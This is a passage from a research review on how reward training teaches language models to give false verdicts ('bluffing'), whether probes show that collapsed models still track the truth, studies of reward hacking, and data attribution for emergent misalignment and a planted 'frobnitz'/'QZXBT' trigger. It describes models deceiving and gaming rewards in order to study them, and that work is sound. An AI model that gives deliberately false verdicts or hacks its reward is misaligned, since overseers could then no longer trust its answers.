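Bottman and Oblomkov turned this account into a simulation. Each instance starts with its own measured log-odds, and all instances of one kind shift together according to the gradient condition. They also assumed that the success rate grows in proportion to the share of replies that are attempts, up to a limit. They fitted the simulation's three constants to runs further from the threshold. They used two versions of the update, one with plain momentum and one that also imitates Adam's rescaling.

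For depth-2 Datalog at a ratio of 0.80, the simulation predicted a survival chance of 0, and none of three runs survived. At 0.93, it predicted a chance between 0.15 and 0.59, and one of two runs survived. At 0.95, it predicted a chance of about 1, and all four runs survived. The two runs at 0.93 were almost equally honest through step 30, so their early results did not show which one would recover.

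The depth-3 forecast is a stricter test because it was in the paper's version history before the runs finished. At a ratio of 0.92, the simulation gave each checker run a 4% to 13% chance of surviving 160 steps. It also predicted that every lottery run would collapse and that the checker runs would stay more honest. No checker run survived, but they ended at 20%, 36% and 47%, while all three lottery runs ended at 0.2% or less. From step 60 on, every checker run was more honest than every lottery run.

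The simple threshold would also have predicted that no run survives at 0.92, so only the difference between the checker and the lottery supports the fuller account. The simulation was less accurate about the path. By step 40, the checker runs had fallen to between 4% and 15% honest, while the version with plain momentum predicted a likely range of 23% to 46%. The lottery runs also collapsed faster than either version predicted.

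### Does the collapsed model still represent the truth?

Bottman and Oblomkov call the collapse bluffing because they found signs that the model still distinguishes true from false. Before training, they fitted a linear probe to the activations of the depth-2 Datalog model at the last token of the prompt. The probe predicted with 99% accuracy whether the goal was derivable. They applied the unchanged probe to ten collapsed models, and a random derivable instance still scored higher than a random underivable one 92% to 99% of the time.

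But the scores had also shifted, and only their order stayed the same. With its original cutoff, the probe classified 55% to 98% of underivable instances as derivable, in line with the models' new answers. In the models that stayed honest or became honest again, the original cutoff was still 91% to 99.6% accurate.

The probe may detect the model's upcoming verdict rather than whether the goal is derivable. The original model answered UNDERIVABLE on about 99% of underivable instances, so the truth and the upcoming verdict nearly always matched in the data used to fit the probe. If training shifted the log-odds of DERIVABLE upwards by a similar amount on every instance, nearly all would cross the cutoff and their order would stay the same. The experiments found this pattern, and a coupling near 1 makes such a shared shift likely. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask the collapsed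 model about the same facts in a neutral setting without these verdicts, as MASK does for beliefs.

Detecting information with a probe also doesn't establish that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that activations can contain leftover information that later computation never uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues tested this in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) with a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had told to answer factual questions deceptively. They split the activations into thousands of features, then ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to a small change in each. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features. In five repetitions, removing 23 features that ranked highly by both measures flipped 10.5% of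 answers on average. Removing the same number that ranked highly only for alignment with the probe flipped 5.9%, and removing random features flipped 1.0%.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes that a belief-like representation should be accurate, logically coherent, uniform across subjects and used by the model to produce its output. The Datalog probe provides evidence of accuracy, at least in the order of its scores, but Bottman and Oblomkov did not test the other three conditions. They also did not use the probe on the code models, which already called about a third of buggy programs correct before training. Some of those replies could be sincere errors. The experiments therefore show that a reward can teach a model to give a false verdict almost every time, but they provide weaker evidence that the model believes the opposite.

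### Why the surrogate worked, and how long its predictions last

Several features of these tasks made the log-odds a good surrogate. The fine-tuned models begin each reply with the verdict, so teacher forcing gives its probability without depending on a reasoning trace. There are only two verdicts, so any probability one loses goes to the other, and making one lie less likely cannot make a different lie more common. It also means that greedy honesty is the share of instances on which the log-odds of the honest verdict are above zero. In the mathematics condition, by contrast, the model states its answer on a final line, and only the simple threshold applies because no second class of items influences the verdict.

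The exact checker also made p measurable and kept a judge's errors out of the reward. Models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters were small enough to train repeatedly. The high couplings helped too, because verdicts on different instances moved almost together, so averages could replace individual inner products. The prediction could be less accurate for a model that treats different kinds of prompt more separately.

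Other forecasts made before training are also more accurate for the first steps than for the end of a run. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how a 1.7-billion-parameter model responds to edits of the reward model, which scores its replies. Their forecast is the covariance, across replies to the same prompt, between a feature and the change in reward. The same quantity determines whether slightly favouring a score raises the deception rate. After 200 steps, features such as headers and lists had moved in the predicted direction in all 20 cases where the forecast had a consistent sign.

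The forecast held for a much shorter time for the gap between the reward model's scores and stronger judges' scores. Over steps 20 to 30, it ranked six controlled edits almost perfectly by their effect on this gap, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation was −0.77. Three realistic replacements of the reward model kept their predicted order, so the reversal is not inevitable. When Wang and colleagues recomputed the covariance after 400 steps, the incentive created by an edit had changed sign in one setting.

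Experiments on reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the intended task, had similar results. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the direction of the starting push correctly predicted whether hacking would die out in 33 of 39 runs, but its size did not predict how the training methods ranked. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found that a model with a higher starting rate of hacking could take longer to reach the point where half its replies were hacks. Repeated runs of the same recipe also reached that point at different times, so *SimHack* uses a simulator fitted to earlier training runs to predict a distribution of times instead of a single one.

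## Do gradients of judged behaviour find the training data responsible?

Gradients of judged behaviour can pick out training examples that contribute more than others to a model's misalignment. But in the most direct test, removing the top-ranked fifth of the data lowered the misalignment rate only from about 45% to 40%. Weak results like this may come from the surrogate, from the method used to estimate each training example's effect, or both. The experiments so far concern broad misalignment or a planted code word, not deception.

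### Running the forecast backwards

Data attribution starts from a finished model and asks which training examples produced a behaviour. It also gives researchers a practical test of a surrogate:

1. Compute the gradient of a behaviour measure φ at the trained model's parameters.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss ℓ(z) on each training example z, and score the example by comparing the two gradients.
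3. Remove the top-ranked examples, or keep only those, and retrain from the same starting point.
4. Measure the behaviour again.

The simplest score is −⟨∇φ, ∇ℓ(z)⟩, which is proportional to the first-order change in φ from one gradient step on z. But z is one example among thousands, and the others may pull the parameters back. Influence functions allow for this with the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss:

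influence of z on φ = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

The correction can change the sign of the score. Suppose a model has two parameters, with ∇φ = (1, 1) and ∇ℓ(z) = (−3, 1). The simple score is +2, so z appears to raise φ. But if H is diagonal with entries 10 and 1, because the rest of the data constrain the first parameter ten times as strongly as the second, the influence is 0.3 − 1 = −0.7, and z appears to lower φ. For a model with a billion parameters, H has 10^18 entries, so researchers approximate it, often with EK-FAC.

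### A judge's scores as the behaviour measure

*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library from the research group EleutherAI that can attribute judged behaviour to training data. The user samples several replies to each prompt and has a language model score them for the behaviour. Bergson then computes a GRPO loss and uses its gradient as ∇φ. It uses the Dr. GRPO variant, which does not divide by the group's standard deviation.

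This is the score-function estimator with a graded label, so the result does not depend on a reply chosen in advance. It is still a surrogate if the measured rate comes from applying a cut-off to the judge's scores.

Jaburi, Paulo and colleagues (2025) applied the recipe in *Mitigating Emergent Misalignment with Data Attribution*. They induced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning a model on bad medical advice, then removed the examples with the most influence on the judged misalignment and retrained. This lowered misalignment about as much as removing the examples flagged by the safety classifier WildGuard, and in some cases more, according to Quirke and colleagues. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, reports that a plain dot product of gradients worked as well as EK-FAC, and that the scores transferred poorly between models of different sizes. Jaburi and colleagues retrained only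 on top-ranked and bottom-ranked subsets, so their test provides little evidence about whether the examples in between were ranked correctly.

### How far the misalignment rate moved

In a later paper from the same group, *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fill that gap. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice, and did the same with car and education advice. They then sampled ten replies to each of 44 questions and had Qwen 3 32B score them from 0 to 9 for alignment. They counted replies that scored below 3 as misaligned. For ∇φ, they weighted each reply's gradient by its score minus the average score for that question.

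They retrained 12 times for each way of filtering the data. These are the results for career advice:

| Training data | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| All examples | about 45% |
| Random 20% removed | almost no change |
| Most influential 20% removed | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% removed | almost 55% |
| 20% most harmful according to WildGuard removed | no significant change |
| 20% least harmful according to WildGuard removed | about 47% |

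The gradient scores therefore contain information that WildGuard's harmfulness scores miss, and they are informative across the whole ranking. When Paulo and colleagues trained on one tenth of the data at a time, the most influential tenth led to a misalignment rate 20 percentage points higher than a random tenth did, and the least influential tenth led to a rate 20 points lower. The rates in between broadly followed the ranking, though not at every step.

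Some of this effect may have little to do with broad misalignment. Training on the least influential 20% also lowered misalignment on career questions, from about 95% to slightly below 80%, so the ranking partly reflects how well each example teaches the narrow task. The questions used for the gradient also partly overlap with those in the final test. Using only half of the questions for the gradient gave similar results, but the final test still included that half.

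The small drop from removing influential examples is less surprising given that a random 5% of the bad advice produced about as much misalignment as the full set. Attribution methods usually assume that the effect of removing a group of examples is the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. This assumption fails badly when the remaining examples are enough to produce the same behaviour.

The method also had plenty of misaligned replies to work with, about 200 out of 440 (45%). For a model that rarely lies, researchers would first need importance sampling or a similar technique to obtain enough lies to trace to training data.

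### Two errors that look alike

If retraining without the top-ranked examples does not change a behaviour, the surrogate φ may not track the behaviour well, in which case φ changes as predicted but the judged rate does not. The attribution method may instead have misestimated the examples' effect on φ, in which case φ does not change as predicted. Researchers can tell these errors apart by measuring both φ and the judged rate after retraining.

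Quirke and colleagues ran a test in which only attribution error is possible. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and used the loss on each of 50 test passages as φ. This loss is differentiable and requires no judge or sampled replies, so the surrogate and the outcome are the same quantity. They retrained the model 400 times and compared the predicted effects of changing the training data with the actual ones.

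| Method | How it estimates an example's effect | Rank correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Differentiates through the whole training run | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | Splits the run into a few segments and treats gradients and curvature as constant in each | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | Approximates the influence function at one checkpoint | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | Does the same with compressed gradients | 0.184 |

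So even with a perfect surrogate, the usual approximations predict the effects of data poorly. They can still be useful, because a ranking that is noisy overall can separate the top fifth from the bottom fifth, as EK-FAC did for Paulo and colleagues. The correlations also come from one small model and from single passages, and a gradient averaged over hundreds of replies may predict these effects better or worse.

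Exact differentiation, or "unrolling", requires the researcher to control the training run and save its intermediate states. It can work on larger models when applied to fine-tuning. Quirke and colleagues used MAGIC to find the 10% of training tokens that most helped a 7-billion-parameter model answer biosecurity questions. Removing them raised the test loss by 0.062, while removing random tokens raised it by 0.003. In principle, MAGIC could also trace judged behaviour to training data, because it only requires the gradient of the behaviour measure at the final parameters. If a prediction then failed, the most likely causes would be the surrogate and the noise in its gradient.

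### When deleting the cause changes little

Epifano tested attribution methods using fixed replies. The model was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, fine-tuned on 6,849 examples of bad medical advice mixed with as many ordinary chats. The measure of behaviour was the log-probability of 71 misaligned answers the model had given earlier. Epifano deleted groups of 685 examples, retrained the model, and checked whether each method's scores predicted the change in this log-probability.

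The best method reached a rank correlation of 0.87 on the ten groups used to develop the methods, but only −0.05 on 20 new random groups. A version that used the margin between misaligned and corrected answers fell from 0.93 to −0.14. Six of the ten development groups were slices of an earlier gradient ranking, which probably made them much easier to tell apart.

The surrogate doesn't explain this failure, because the prediction and the outcome concerned the same log-probability. But random groups contain similar amounts of bad advice, and retraining with a different seed changed the results considerably, so the test could have missed a modest ability to rank examples. A separate weakness of the surrogate is that 67 of the 71 answers were to one question about gender roles, so even a perfect attribution method would mostly have found the data behind the answers to that question.

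Deleting bad advice from the training data reduced misalignment only slightly. With all the bad advice in place, 28.5% of the model's coherent replies were misaligned. Deleting a random quarter of it lowered this to 26.8%, and deleting half lowered it to 26.3%. Replacing the same examples with correct answers lowered it to 19.5% and 14.1%, respectively. An attribution method could therefore identify harmful examples correctly and still appear to fail a deletion test.

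Even with replacement, however, the gradient ranking did only about as well as random selection. Correcting its top 685 examples gave a misalignment rate of 25.1%, compared with 25.7% from rewriting 685 random examples from the whole mixture, half of them harmless. A language model that read the training data and picked the 685 most harmful examples did better, at 22.3%. This cost a few dollars, while the gradient methods took almost 12 hours on a high-end processor.

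Rosser and Lee (2026), in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, also found that reading the data worked better. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless chats, removed the half that each method ranked highest, and retrained:

| Method | Bad examples removed | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
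| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Similar changes in activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe on activations | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |

EK-FAC removed more bad examples than the activation method but left twice as much misalignment. Unless this difference is noise from retraining, the bad examples EK-FAC removed contributed less to the misalignment than those the activation method removed.

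A judge has an advantage here because the bad examples look bad. Rosser and Lee had much less success with ordinary habits that OLMo 3 picks up in fine-tuning, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. For every habit except refusing harmful requests, removing the top-ranked 10% or 25% of documents generally worked no better than removing random ones, whichever ranking method they used. Fine-tuning on coding problems alone also brought out many of these habits. Rosser and Lee suspect that the habits were already present in the model and that almost any assistant-style data elicits them. If deception arises in the same way, there may be no small set of responsible examples to find, even with a perfect surrogate and exact attribution.

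### Tracing behaviour learned from rewards

Reinforcement learning complicates attribution further because the training examples are the model's own replies. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) presents BehaviorTrace, a set of tests based on a behaviour with a known cause. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct learned to respond to the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Ten written examples introduced the link, and a bonus reward for some replies containing "QZXBT" then strengthened it during the first 200 of 1,000 GRPO steps. An attribution method should give its highest ranks to the replies that earned the bonus.

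The training data did contain a cause of the behaviour. In a closely related set-up, where the bonus continued throughout training, removing the rewarded replies and retraining lowered the rate of "QZXBT" by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of other replies did not change the rate.

At first sight, gradient attribution worked. This table gives the share of top-ranked replies that had earned the bonus:

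| Ranking | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the behaviour gradient | 40.4% | 38.3% | 42.1% |
| Size of the training gradient alone | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| Chance | 9.4% | 9.4% | 8.6% |

But the size of the gradient did about as well without using any information about the behaviour. GRPO learns only from groups with mixed rewards, and the bonus created such groups, so steps with large gradients tended to be those where the bonus was active. Among the early steps that changed the model, every method performed at about chance. All replies in a step shared one gradient, so no method could tell them apart.

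Nautiyal then computed a separate gradient for each reply in a new set. By this stage, 82% to 93% of replies contained the code word, and replies without it were unusual for the model. The average log-probability of a reply's tokens predicted whether it contained the code word at least as well as any gradient method. After correction for log-probability, gradient direction separated the two kinds of reply with an AUC of 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 in the three runs, where 0.5 is chance. When Nautiyal drew a new sample of replies from the second model, its AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53. A single run and sample could therefore have suggested either that gradient direction separates the replies or that it does not.

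Nautiyal compared the gradient of the code word's tokens in real replies with two behaviour gradients. The cosines were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30 when the behaviour gradient came from "QZXBT" where it occurred in the model's own replies, and −0.03, 0.00 and −0.11 when it came from "QZXBT" placed artificially at the start of a reply. Moving the word to an unnatural position removed the signal, and in one run reversed it. A fixed reply containing a lie in wording the model would never use could mislead attribution in the same way, although a lie has no single telltale word and may behave differently.

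### Fixed replies or judged samples?

No published study appears to compare a fixed-reply measure with a judged-sample measure on the same training data for deception or misalignment. Paulo and colleagues had some success with judged samples, and Epifano had none with fixed replies. But their experiments also differ in the model, the data, the size of the trainable adapter and the groups of examples they compared, so the contrast is weak evidence that judged samples work better.

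The nearest direct comparison concerns ordinary task performance. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *NICE Data Selection for Instruction Tuning in LLMs with Non-differentiable Evaluation Metric*, used policy gradients to select training data that should improve a measured result, such as the share of generated programs that pass their tests. This data outperformed data selected using the loss on fixed reference answers. The result supports differentiating the measured outcome where possible, but models usually succeed at such tasks far more often than they produce a rare lie.

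Other researchers avoid both kinds of reply-based gradient. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) argues that gradients from single test examples can favour training data with similar wording over data with similar meaning, and uses a direction in the model's activations as the behaviour measure. *In-the-Wild Model Organisms* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) ranks data by the similarity of changes in activations. Removing the top-ranked preference pairs cut a harmful behaviour in OLMo 2 by 63%, and swapping the preferred and rejected replies in those pairs cut it by 78%. Both reductions were larger than those from gradient-based attribution.
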